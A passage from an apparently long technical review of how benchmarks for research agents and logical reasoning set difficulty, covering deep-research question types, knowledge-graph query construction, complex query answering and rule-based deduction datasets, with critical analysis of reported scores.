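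Questions about intersecting sources vary more. In one, a doctoral student describes a software project and asks how novel it is. A colleague installed several libraries in early 2023, and the student added the latest release of another in September 2024. The older libraries relied on version 1 of a component called Pydantic, while the new one needs version 2, so the software could not have run as described without changes to the older libraries. The system is supposed to notice this, but the student doesn't mention Pydantic's versions, so it has to look up what each library needed at each date.

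One ordering question asks for the 20 Chinese investment funds that grew most on 14 January 2025, and then for the difference between the highest and lowest share price among them. The worked answer is 1.4590 − 0.7699 = 0.6891 yuan. Its list contains only ten different funds, because it counts share classes of the same fund separately. Someone who counted each fund once would need a different list. Because the answer depends on two prices, a system could miss several of the other funds and still give the right answer.

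One example of a false-premise question is a request for a summary of draft guidance on valuing generative AI assets, supposedly issued in 2025 by the body that sets US accounting standards. No such guidance exists, and the system has to say so.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 systems. GPT-5 graded the answers, and experts then reviewed the grades. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by type for five of the systems.

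| System | Following a chain | Intersecting sources | Ordering data | Rejecting a false premise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Deep Research | 1.5 | 4.9 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 19.9 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 10.8 | 3.9 | 22.5 | 32.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3, reasoning without search | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 46.9 | 12.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.4 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 28.6 | 8.3 |

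For five of the 16 systems, including three of those above, the published chart has the last three question types in the wrong columns. The table above corrects this using the scores for individual tasks. Liu and colleagues cite a score of 32.7% for Perplexity on intersecting sources as a sign that better search helps systems combine evidence, but that score is for questions with false premises. No system got more than 7% of the intersection questions right.

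Grok's headline average of 19.9% may also be wrong. Its 26.3% average for ordering is higher than its published score on any single ordering task, which is impossible. The most likely cause is a misplaced decimal point, since the figures agree if its 5.0% on one of those tasks should be 50%. If 5.0% is right, Grok's overall average falls to about 17.1% and Perplexity has the highest average.

The average gives each question type equal weight, so the 49 false-premise questions count for a quarter of it. Qwen3 came third without any search, mainly because it recognised 22 of the 23 invented reports in one task. That task includes no real reports, so a model that labelled every report as invented would get a perfect score. In another task, systems had to fill in a figure from several companies' reports, some of which did not contain it, and all 16 systems scored zero.

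Liu and colleagues also give each system a search score and a reasoning score. They assign every task a fixed split, such as 90% search and 10% reasoning for the GitHub question, without checking what each system found. A wrong answer therefore lowers both scores, whatever caused it. WebDetective's separate scores are more informative because they depend on the pages each agent opened.

### Whether the mathematics helps

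In category theory, arrows must join end to end, so that an arrow from A to B and another from B to C give one from A to C. Liu and colleagues apply this to questions that depend on each other, web pages that support each other, and claims that imply each other. They describe intersecting sources as a pullback:

P = {(x, y) : f(x) = g(y)}

Here x comes from one source and y from another, and f and g give the feature on which they must match. For example, x could be a person in a company register and y a person in a court record, with f and g giving their identity numbers. P is the set of matching pairs, which database users call a join.

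This describes record matching precisely, but it doesn't fit the software question well, because the hard part there is thinking to look up the versions. The mathematics also requires an ideal reasoner to turn every link between pages into a logical implication, which is too strong because web pages often link to claims they dispute.

Liu and colleagues justify rejecting an invented report by drawing on the Yoneda lemma, a theorem that an object is determined by its relations to all other objects. But a search reveals only some of those relations, and it might find as little trace of a real but obscure report as of an invented one. Their main theorem establishes that the collections of questions, pages and claims are valid categories, but this is true of almost anything with arrows that can be composed, and it does not predict which questions will be hard.

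The best argument for the mathematics is that it suggested improvements. Liu and colleagues built a system that records every search, then added steps that compare claims across sources before the system writes its answer. These steps raised the average score from 10.5% to 13.3% with GPT-5 and from 10.8% to 11.8% with Grok-4.1-fast. Because of how the average is weighted, the larger gain could come from as few as six more correct answers. A designer could also have arrived at both the search record and the comparison steps from the ordinary advice to keep notes and check sources against each other. The classification is useful, but describing it without the mathematics would have led to the same questions and scores.

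### How much inference a worked-out answer needs

The tasks in these benchmarks require at least four different operations, and low scores on each can have causes other than poor reasoning.

| Operation | Example | Does the question indicate the method? | Other causes of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic over collected facts | Air pressure on Mount Fuji, BYD's tariff exposure | Yes | Figures recalled from memory, unstated assumptions, errors in the answer key |
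| Sorting, filtering and counting | The top 20 funds, months of negative migration | Yes | Files that the agent can't open, strict scoring, unclear units |
| Finding a rule that the question does not mention | A trade that exceeds a legal limit | No | Doubt about whether the user wants a check |
| Deduction from rules and facts | The incompatible software versions | No | The same doubt, and exceptions that the question writer overlooked |

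Arithmetic is a kind of deduction, since the result follows from the inputs by fixed rules. But in the arithmetic and sorting examples, as in the arithmetic step in OmanicBench, the question indicates which rule to use, and a program can apply it. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the system found the right figures but weak evidence of logical synthesis. Most of these cases are better described as fact aggregation followed by a calculation.

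The trade question, one of ten of its kind among the intersection questions, comes closer to logical synthesis. The user gives an ordinary instruction to buy or sell, and the system has to infer that a legal limit might apply, find it, look up a current figure such as the fund's net asset value, and work out that the trade would exceed the limit. This resembles Ana Lind's travel pass, because a system that doesn't consider the limit has no sign that it is missing information. Two of the 16 systems answered one of the ten questions correctly, and the rest answered none.

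The software question requires finding an unmentioned rule and drawing a conclusion from it. On the 25 questions of this kind, Gemini 3 Pro's deep research system scored 16%, Gemini 3 Pro without search scored 12%, and the other systems scored zero. A system could score low because it failed to find or apply the rule, or because it answered only what was asked. The student asked about novelty, and a reviewer who addressed only that would have scored zero. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by asking the same systems directly whether the software could have run. Benchmarks of pure deduction avoid the problem by stating the rules and asking for the conclusion.

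All of these scores come from models released by spring 2026. Newer models have nearly solved BrowseComp, so these scores may be out of date too, especially where the obstacle was opening files or finding figures.

### Questions with a single goal

Even the hardest of these questions has one short answer, but much real research does not. Two lookups in a MuSiQue question belong together because the answer to one appears in the other, whereas the sub-questions in a study of air quality and pneumonia deaths are connected by a shared goal. A researcher has to decide which regions and years to compare and whether to allow for age and smoking, since finding the death rate in one region doesn't show that smoking matters.

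Paul and colleagues developed DeepSynth's questions from hypotheses that could inform someone's decision, rather than writing inverted questions like those in BrowseComp. They concede that open-form answers might suit their tasks better, but they required short, structured answers so that a program could check them. As a result, a DeepSynth question usually specifies the comparison to make, whereas in open research choosing the comparison is part of the work.

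Grading a full report is harder because there may be several good ways to divide the question. A grader can check whether a source supports each claim, but judging whether the report left out an important sub-question takes knowledge of the subject. Xie and colleagues decided against having a language model give each report a single score because such scores can change noticeably with the choice of judge.

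The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. On DeepResearch Bench, which evaluates long reports, OpenAI Deep Research scored 46.5% and Grok Deep Research 38.2%. On the category-theory benchmark, Grok scored 19.9% and OpenAI 11.4%. Two products are too few to establish a pattern, but a good score on written reports evidently does not guarantee one on questions with checkable answers.

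## Setting difficulty with the structure of the query

A writer can control what a checkable question requires by writing it as a logical query before putting it into words. The query runs on a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each connect two things by a relation, such as (Steven Spielberg, directed, *Jaws*). Wikidata is one example. A computer can list every answer to the query, so the writer can check the answer and count the steps in advance. Several recent projects use the shape of the query to set how hard a question is. But research on knowledge graphs has shown that a query can look complicated and still require very little inference.

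### From a query to a sentence

The question about the birthplace of the director of *Jaws* corresponds to this query:

?x : ∃y. directed(y, *Jaws*) ∧ born_in(y, x)

Here ?x marks the answer to be found, ∃y means "there is a y such that", and ∧ means "and". Literally, the query is for an x such that some y directed *Jaws* and was born in x. In ordinary English, it is "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?", where "the director" replaces y.

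Chains like this are only one kind of query. Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors*, use the example of finding drugs that interact with proteins associated with a disease:

?d : ∃p. interacts(d, p) ∧ (a condition on p)

Suppose that disease 1 is associated with proteins A and B, and disease 2 with proteins B and C. Drug 1 interacts with A, drug 2 with B, and drug 3 with C. The table shows the answers for four conditions, and what happens if the graph lacks the fact that B is associated with disease 2.

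| Operator | Condition on the protein | Answer | Answer without the B fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Associated with disease 1 | Drugs 1 and 2 | Drugs 1 and 2 |
| Intersection (∧) | Associated with disease 1 and disease 2 | Drug 2 | None |
| Union (∨) | Associated with disease 1 or disease 2 | Drugs 1, 2 and 3 | Drugs 1, 2 and 3 |
| Negation (¬) | Associated with disease 1 and not with disease 2 | Drug 1 | Drugs 1 and 2 |

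Each operator requires something different of the reader. In a chain, the reader has to use the proteins found in one lookup to do the next. In an intersection, the reader also has to compare two lists. A union requires both lists if the reader wants every drug, but only one list if a single correct drug is enough. A negation requires a complete list of what to exclude. If the B fact is missing, the intersection has no answer, which a reader would notice, but the negation gains a wrong answer with no sign that a fact is missing. Missing the staff circular in the travel-pass example has the same effect, because an exception works like a negation.

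### One relation that stands for two

A sentence can also leave out a step. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, built 2WikiMultiHopQA by filling templates with Wikidata facts and attaching the matching Wikipedia summaries. Its largest group of questions states both steps of a chain, as in the question of who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*. But for 7,478 of the 192,606 questions, the researchers used 28 rules such as this one, in which b is the father of a:

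father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ grandfather(a, c)

One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The query is an ordinary chain from the 7th Earl to his father, the 6th Earl, and on to the 5th. The question mentions only one relation, so the reader has to know that a paternal grandfather is a father's father and look for the father first. The reader can then infer that the 5th Earl is the 7th Earl's grandfather, even if no paragraph states it. This is a simple case of logical synthesis, though the rule is common knowledge and the answer is still a name to copy.

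Whether the rule makes the questions harder depends on the metric. Ho and colleagues' baseline model had a higher F1 on these questions than on plain chains (62.6 against 59.9), but fewer of its answers were exactly right (41.1% against 50.4%). Shared family names probably explain much of this difference. A model that stops one step early and answers "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter" has five of the six words right, for an F1 of 83.

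The query also doesn't determine how a model finds the answer. Ho and colleagues required the first paragraph of each chain to mention the linking person or thing but not the answer. Even so, a model that read one paragraph at a time reached an F1 of 55.9 on their benchmark, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. They conclude that many of their questions need several hops, but the single-paragraph model also scored well above a multi-hop model from 2018, which reached 41.0 on the same benchmark.

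The text may not support the facts in the query either. In eight of 100 sampled questions, the Wikipedia sentence did not match the Wikidata fact. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the sentence the program chose describes her only as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation.

### What the builder fixes in advance

Four more recent projects let the builder make questions harder by making the query's structure more complex. The first three build the question around a known answer, much as BrowseComp did. None of the four describes using negation.

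InfoSeek, a training set from Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, sets the size of a tree. A constraint satisfaction problem gives several conditions that together fit one answer. For example, only Alan Turing took a PhD at Princeton in 1938, was born in London and graduated from Cambridge. In a hierarchical version, some of the conditions are questions themselves, so the solver might first have to work out which university the question means. Xia and colleagues define the set of answers to a question x as

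H(x) = S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) ∩ H(y₁) ∩ … ∩ H(yₘ)

where S(c) is the set of things that meet condition c, and each y is a sub-question. Read literally, this formula would intersect a set of people with a set of universities and find nothing in common. It leaves out the relation that leads from a university back to its graduates.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, include that relation. They write R(V) for everything that stands in relation R to some member of the set V, and build questions by combining such sets with intersections and unions. Their example asks for players born in the 90s who played for a certain team in the 2004–05 season, where the team is East German and dates from 1966:

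T = R_playIn(T₁) ∩ (R_playAt({2004}) ∪ R_playAt({2005})) ∩ R_bornIn(birth years)

The inner set T₁ holds the East German teams founded in the right year, which leaves Berliner FC Dynamo. The builder then makes the question harder by replacing the clues at the outer edge, such as the founding year, with descriptions that lead to them. The number of layers controls the difficulty. Working from the edge inwards is meant to stop a solver from guessing the answer from a clue next to it and ignoring the rest.

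The example also shows that a query and its sentence may not match. The printed formula gives the founding year as 1996 and allows birth years from 1900 to 1999. A player born in the 1990s would have been at most 15 in that season, so the formula's range of birth years probably fits the listed answers better than the sentence does.

*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions, controls how many candidates fit each clue. It uses a graph of about 7.6 million Wikipedia articles and 265 million links. For a clue that connects A to B, the search space is everything of the same type as A that also links to B. If A is a footballer and B is a club, the search space is every footballer whose article links to the club's. The builders avoid well-known people or things and clues with small search spaces. They also structure each question as either a tree, whose branches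 are separate sub-problems, or a denser graph, whose clues refer to one another and so cannot be solved separately.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a pipeline for training questions with two separate controls. One is the number of hops, and the other is the number of things in the chain that appear only as descriptions. The settings run from two hops with nothing disguised to six hops with four things disguised. The pipeline works as follows:

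1. Follow links between Wikipedia articles to form a chain, and discard it if any link lacks a supporting quotation.
2. Write the question from a recognisable starting point towards the hidden answer, referring to each thing in between only by its relation to the one before.
3. List everything that satisfies the last relation. If there are several candidates, add attributes that together fit only the intended answer.
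4. Replace the names to be disguised with descriptions taken from their own articles, and reject any version in which a name survives.
5. Keep the question only if a strong model fails all eight attempts from memory, and an agent with a search tool succeeds at least once in eight attempts but not too often in the first four.

With controls like these, a builder could test chain length and disguise separately, which DeepResearch-9K did not do. But the K2-Horizon settings raise both controls together, so a builder would have to add settings that raise only one.

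### Making every clue necessary

Xia and colleagues call a question underdetermined when it has too few conditions and therefore several right answers. An overdetermined question has one condition that is enough to identify the answer, so a solver can ignore the others. For example, if the question about Turing also included the condition that the person wrote "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a solver would not need to look up Princeton's graduates.

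To prevent this, Xia and colleagues require that no condition's set of candidates contains another's. This rule is too weak. Suppose that three conditions leave the candidates {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. These sets satisfy the rule, but any two conditions are enough to identify A, so the third is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues have a stricter rule for their trees. The answer must be the only candidate that fits all three of its clues, and any two clues must leave more than one candidate. The sets {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D} would pass, because only A is in all three and each pair of sets shares another candidate.

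Zhao and colleagues can apply this rule because a program can compare all the candidates in their graph. For the denser shapes, it searches the whole graph for a second set of things with the same types and links. Annotators could confirm a unique answer for only 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, they found no alternative but couldn't rule one out. The graph records only the links that Wikipedia's editors made, and a vague English clue may fit things that lack the link it describes.

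The other projects check less of this. InfoSeek's builders gave a language model the needed pages mixed with distractors, then removed questions that it got wrong or that had several answers. This check can find a second answer only if the supplied pages suggest one. WebShaper's questions may have several answers by design, as the one about the footballers does. When its builders replace a clue with a sub-question, they check only that the clue is the right type of answer, not that it is correct.

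K2-Horizon's pipeline ensures that the last step of the chain has only one answer, but it has no comparable check on the disguised entities in earlier steps. If a description there fits two people, the question could have a second valid answer. Adding attributes to exclude rival answers can also weaken the chain, because each one gives the solver another way to find the answer without following the hops. This is presumably why the builders require each attribute to fit many other entities as well.

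### Does accuracy fall as the setting rises?

Only two of the four projects report accuracy at different settings, and in both the effect is small. For InfoSeek, Xia and colleagues gave the questions to Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to reason step by step:

| Things in the tree | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,841 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 15,263 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 15,051 | 9.0% |
| 6 | 17,714 | 7.4% |
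| 7 or more | 269 | 5.9% |

They conclude that their method controls the complexity of the reasoning. Accuracy roughly halves from the smallest trees to the largest, but most questions are in the middle three groups, whose accuracies differ by less than two points. The model was also answering without a search tool, as far as the description shows, so its score mainly reflects what it could remember or guess. To test the tree's effect, one could give a model the pages and check whether questions with larger trees are still harder.

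On LoHoSearch, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 11.9% of the tree questions and 8.0% of the graph questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the graphs' cross-links. With fewer than 300 questions of each kind, the gap could easily be chance. The graph questions also involve more things on average (10.0 against 7.9). The benchmark's builders had already removed questions that an earlier DeepSeek model answered correctly several times, which lowers both scores and may hide a difference between tree and graph questions.

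LoHoSearch is hard overall. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 34.7% and the next best scored 16.0%, while the strongest models had passed 90% on BrowseComp. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded, it needed 61 tool calls on average, compared with 35 on BrowseComp. But a large search space mostly adds candidates to check, which is still fact aggregation. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried each question 16 times, it found the right answer at least once for 38.3% of them, up from 9.3% with one try. Many failures may therefore come from searching in the wrong place rather than from failing to combine the clues.

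Models trained on WebShaper's questions did better on two web-agent benchmarks than models trained on questions expanded in a straight line. This supports using the questions for training, but WebShaper does not report accuracy by number of layers.

K2-Horizon's last step measures difficulty directly, so it rejects six-hop questions that happen to be easy. The measurement is noisy, though, because a model that could recall the answer one time in ten would still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The test also doesn't show why a question is hard. A two-hop question could pass because one article is difficult to find. The report gives no success rates for the different settings.

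### Complex queries with one missing link

Researchers who work directly on knowledge graphs had the same problem in a form that is easier to measure. Real knowledge graphs lack many true facts, so researchers test whether a model can answer queries when some links are missing, a task called complex query answering. They hide some of a graph's links and choose queries whose answers depend on them.

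Arakelyan and colleagues used a link predictor, a model that scores how likely a single fact is to be true. For a complex query, they combined the scores of its links, for example by multiplying them, so a chain with links scored 0.9 and 0.5 would get 0.45. Although the predictor had trained only on single links, this method ranked a correct answer in the top three 8% to 40% more often than models trained on millions of complex queries.

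Part of the explanation may be that the test queries weren't very complex. The usual benchmarks count an answer as hard if reaching it requires predicting at least one missing link, a standard that *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023) equates with "non-trivial" reasoning. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counts how many links are missing. One query is for actors in films shot in New York City and distributed on Blu-ray, and each answer depends on three links. To reach Kirsten Dunst through *Spider-Man 2*, a model has to predict only one of them, because the other two are in its training data. To reach Andy Serkis through *King Kong*, it has to predict all three.

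The table gives the share of test answers at the two extremes on the two standard benchmarks. The remaining answers lie in between.

| Query | FB15k-237, one link missing | FB15k-237, all missing | NELL995, one link missing | NELL995, all missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of two links | 98.1% | 1.9% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Chain of three links | 97.2% | 0.1% | 95.6% | 0.1% |
| Intersection of two | 96.0% | 4.0% | 94.0% | 6.0% |
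| Intersection of three | 91.6% | 0.2% | 87.4% | 0.5% |
| Intersection of two, then a link | 96.7% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 0.2% |
| Chain of two, intersected with a link | 86.8% | 0.2% | 49.5% | 0.9% |

The share of about 98% that Gregucci and colleagues highlight is right for chains of two links, and most other query types come close. The main exception is the last row on NELL995, where another 49.0% of the answers reduce to an intersection of two missing links. *CQD-SHAP* (2025), a later paper on explaining such models' answers, cites the same split for chains of two links.

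The skew follows from how the benchmarks hide links. If a builder hides one link in ten at random, a chain of two has at least one hidden link 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²) and two hidden links 1% of the time (0.1²). Only chains with at least one hidden link qualify for the test, so about one in 19 of the test chains requires predicting both links. For chains of three, about one in 271 requires predicting all three. Longer queries therefore look harder, even though a smaller share of them requires predicting every link.

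Answers with only one missing link can distort the overall score by hiding poor results on harder answers. Researchers rank all candidates and take the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, so first place counts 1 and fourth place 0.25, then average these values and multiply by 100. On chains of three links in FB15k-237, a strong method called QTO scored 15.6 overall. It scored 15.8 on answers with one missing link but only 5.0 on those with all three missing, and the low score on the latter hardly affected the total. Gregucci and colleagues also changed Arakelyan's method to give every link in the training data the maximum score. This raised its score on intersections of three in NELL995 from 51.8 to 57.8, so remembering known links accounts for a large part of the benchmark scores.

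The structure of unions was misleading in a different way. Unions of two links had looked much harder than single links, with one model scoring 16.2 on unions and 42.8 on single links. When the researchers kept only answers for which both halves of the "or" were true, the union score rose to 40.7. They regard the original difficulty as an artefact. But an answer that satisfies only one half of an "or" question is still correct, so some of the difficulty may have been genuine.

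### Balanced queries and a method that only counts

Gregucci and colleagues rebuilt both benchmarks so that each level of difficulty has the same number of answers. For chains of three links, they drew 10,000 answers with one missing link, 10,000 with two and 10,000 with three. They also added chains and intersections of four links. In a third benchmark, the training data contains earlier events and the test questions are about later ones, which is closer to how real graphs grow.

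Scores fell sharply, with QTO's score on intersections of three in FB15k-237 dropping from 54.6 to 10.1, and no method was best on most query types any more. The change in balance can't easily explain the whole drop, because about a third of the new answers still need only one link. Those would have contributed around 18 points if QTO had handled them as well as before. The scores are averages over queries rather than answers, so the shares aren't exact, but the new queries are probably harder in some other way too.

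In *Counting Still Counts* (2025), Brunink, Daza and colleagues compared neural methods on these benchmarks with query relaxation, which needs no training. Their example asks for the location of the baseball team that Aaron Judge plays for, when the graph lacks both facts. The method works like this:

1. Replace Aaron Judge with "anyone" and count how many paths lead from a baseball player through a team to each location. In the example, the USA and Canada tie with five paths each.
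2. Break ties with a cruder count, here of how often each place is the location of anything. The USA wins, 100 to 80.
3. Break any remaining ties by the total number of links that point to each place.

The method returns the USA for any player in the same position because it does not use the player's identity. It resembles the HotpotQA model that answered questions that had been cut down to five words.

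Brunink and colleagues correctly conclude that neural methods do not consistently outperform this counting, but QTO, one of the best of them, beat it in 20 of 21 comparisons across seven query types and three benchmarks, and lost the other by 0.2 points. Its advantage is often large on intersections. On chains of three, however, QTO scored 3.7, 8.0 and 1.4 on the three benchmarks, while counting scored 3.9, 5.2 and 1.3. These chains require the longest series of dependent predictions, and the methods built for them add little on two of the three benchmarks. Brunink and colleagues also found that the neural methods and counting put mostly different answers at the top and that combining them improved the results, so the neural models are not simply counting.

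### What a builder has to check

The number of hops in a query is the length of its description, and a system may have to do much less to reach the answer. In the knowledge-graph benchmarks, the training data had already supplied most of the steps. In text questions, a model's memory or a revealing clue can do the same. To keep the structure and the required work together, a builder needs to check several things:

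- **One answer.** Run the query and confirm that only one answer fits, then look for rivals outside the graph, which may be incomplete.
- **No spare clues.** Remove each clue in turn and run the query again. The list of answers should grow every time. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, apply a version of this test to training questions, discarding any that a subset of the starting clues would answer equally well.
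- **Unknown links.** Count only the links that the system lacks. For a language model, this means asking for each link without any text, or replacing real names with invented ones as SynthWorlds does.
- **A matching sentence.** Have someone who hasn't seen the query answer the English question, and compare the two answers.
- **A simple rival.** Test a method that ignores part of the query, such as relaxation or a model that reads one paragraph. If it does nearly as well, a high score is weak evidence that a system followed the structure.
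- **One change at a time.** Raise one control while holding the others still, and measure accuracy before filtering out easy questions.

These checks apply to the question, but a system may still answer it without using every link. Sun, Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish three outcomes for agents that query a graph. An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer, reached if it appears among the facts the agent retrieved, and supported only if running the query on those facts alone returns it.

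Even a question that passes every check and gets a supported answer may involve only lookups and list comparisons. In the travel-pass question, a negation can express that a general rule doesn't apply to Ana Lind, but none of the four operators can subtract six years from the age limit.

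## Setting difficulty with rules and proofs

Unlike knowledge-graph queries, deduction benchmarks include written rules. They give a system facts and rules in ordinary sentences and ask whether another statement follows. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, contrast this with HotpotQA, where a system has to learn from examples which steps are valid. In their RuleTaker datasets, every question states its rules, and the rules change from one question to the next.

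### A question with a three-step proof

Suppose an invented museum has these facts and rules.

Facts:

1. Mira is a volunteer.
2. Mira has passed the safety course.
3. Mira works on Saturdays.
4. Tom is suspended.

Rules:

- A: Volunteers who have passed the safety course are trained.
- B: Trained people who are not suspended hold a key.
- C: Key holders who work on Saturdays open the museum.
- D: Suspended people return their uniform.

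The question is whether Mira opens the museum. Facts 1 and 2 and rule A imply that she is trained. Nothing shows that she is suspended, so by rule B she holds a key. Fact 3 and rule C then imply that she opens the museum. Proof depth is the number of inference steps on the longest path from the premises to the conclusion, which is three here. Rule D allows the valid inference that Tom returns his uniform, but this is irrelevant to the question.

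A program can work out the answer. Clark and colleagues generate each question as logical formulas, with up to 16 facts and nine rules chosen at random. The program applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In the museum example, the first round adds that Mira is trained and that Tom returns his uniform, the second that Mira holds a key, and the third that she opens the museum. Templates then turn the formulas into English. If a statement has several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest one.

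Rule B contains a "not", so the program also needs a policy on missing facts. Clark and colleagues make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the program can't prove as false, so Mira counts as not suspended. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added a version with the open-world assumption, under which a statement can be true, false or unknown. The answer to the museum question then becomes "unknown", because the text doesn't rule out that Mira is suspended. Adding the fact "Mira is not suspended" would make the answer "true" again.

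Solvers often check an open-world conclusion by assuming its opposite and looking for a contradiction. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a check to train small models. A step is valid if the premises are consistent with it and inconsistent with its negation. "Mira opens the museum" fails because the premises allow a situation in which she is suspended and doesn't open it. Ali and colleagues also check whether the earlier steps already imply the new one, so that a model gets no reward for repeating itself.

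### What makes a question harder

A question writer has at least five controls, which the museum can illustrate:

| Control | Change to the museum question | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Proof depth | Add "Whoever opens the museum turns off the alarm" and ask whether Mira turns it off | The proof has four steps |
| Number of rules | Add twenty rules about the café and the ticket desk | There is more to check before each step |
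| Distractors | Add "Trained people who work on Saturdays lead tours" | One more valid step leads nowhere |
| Negation | Add "Anyone with an overdue loan is suspended" | Before using rule B, the reader has to check Mira's loans |
| Search space | Replace fact 1 with "Either Mira or Tom is a volunteer, but not both" | The reader has to consider two possible situations |

The effect of depth depends on the questions a model was trained on. Clark and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on questions up to a given depth and tested it on questions up to depth five. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

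| Depth of test question | Trained on depth 0 | Trained up to depth 1 | Trained up to depth 2 | Trained up to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

The lowest scores fall below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests a systematic mistake. A model trained only on stated facts had probably learned to treat everything unstated as false. It would then reject each conclusion that needed a rule and accept its negation. Training on questions up to depth three was enough for questions at depth five.

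However, correct answers did not always come with correct proofs. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to write a proof along with each answer. About 99% of its answers were correct at every depth, but the share of fully correct proofs fell from 99.6% at depth 0 to 86.4% at depth 5, where roughly one in eight correct answers lacked a correct proof.

Part of the difficulty of a proof is choosing which step to take. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) presents PrOntoQA, a dataset built from invented worlds described in formal logic, so that a model's written reasoning can be translated back into a symbolic proof. GPT-3 and InstructGPT usually made correct individual steps, but when several valid steps were available, they did not explore them systematically. In the museum example, such a model might derive that Tom returns his uniform and never go back to reasoning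 about Mira.

To separate the effect of the number of rules from that of distractors, a benchmark builder has to vary the two independently. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, using lists of conditions that each offer at most two alternatives, such as "either Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". The model has to decide whether any assignment of people to teams meets every condition. In one type of problem, a chain of conditions rules out every assignment. As the list grew from 5 conditions to 100, accuracy on this type fell from 100% to 76.7% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 91.7% to 40.0% for GPT-OSS-120B.

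The researchers then added filler conditions about other people, which could not affect the answer. Filler lowered accuracy on all three types of solvable problem when the essential conditions stayed the same. But at the same total length, one type was easier with a short essential part and some filler than with a long essential part alone. Length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless a benchmark's builder also reports how much of the text affects the answer.

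Negation is harder to assess because the word covers two different demands, and counting the "nots" in a question doesn't distinguish them. In the problems of Es-sebbani and colleagues, changing conditions from positive to negative, which only flips a sign, made no significant difference. Showing that Mira is not suspended under the closed-world assumption takes more work, because the reader has to check every rule that could suspend her and find that none applies.

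The search space is the number of situations a reader may have to consider. RuleTaker's random rules usually keep it small, but *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) shows that the same rule language can express 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. Solving 3SAT means deciding whether some choice of yes/no values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has three alternatives. The paper uses the connection to 3SAT to find hard questions that look like ordinary RuleTaker ones.

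*ZebraLogic* (2025) uses logic-grid puzzles, whose search space a benchmark builder can calculate. In a typical puzzle, each person in a row of houses has a different drink, pet and so on, and the clues leave one possible arrangement. Three houses with three attributes allow (3!)³ = 216 arrangements before the solver uses any clues. Five houses with five attributes allow (5!)⁵, or about 25 billion.

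### Does accuracy collapse suddenly?

If a model made independent errors at each step, its accuracy would fall gradually as proofs got longer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, report a different pattern. They gave each question a complexity score:

complexity = √( weighted count of logical operators + weight × number of hops )

The operators include "and", "or", "not", "if" and "all". Accuracy stayed fairly stable over some ranges of the score and dropped sharply in one or two others. At the highest scores it was close to one third, the rate expected from guessing among "true", "false" and "unknown". This pattern appeared in all 16 models tested, including several sizes of Qwen and Gemma, two small versions of GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek V3.1.

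They compare the drops to water freezing and attribute them to intrinsic properties of current models. The evidence for this is weak. Their score correlated with accuracy at about −0.40 and the number of hops alone at −0.37, so the score adds little to a simple hop count. Their finding that neither extra training nor step-by-step reasoning moved the point of collapse comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

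A sudden drop in accuracy can also come from a limit on output length. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of the models that Es-sebbani and colleagues tested, fell from 95% on impossible lists of 5 conditions to 0% on lists of 50. It often reached the limit before finishing its answer, and the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. This can happen even if the model was reasoning correctly up to that point, so a builder who finds a sudden drop should check how many answers were cut off.

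### Asking for more than a verdict

Some models favour one answer when they guess. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B called 88.3% of the impossible lists possible. They therefore also asked models to assign people to teams, so that a program could check the assignment. On one type of list with 50 conditions, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "possible" every time, but only 8.3% of its assignments met all the conditions.

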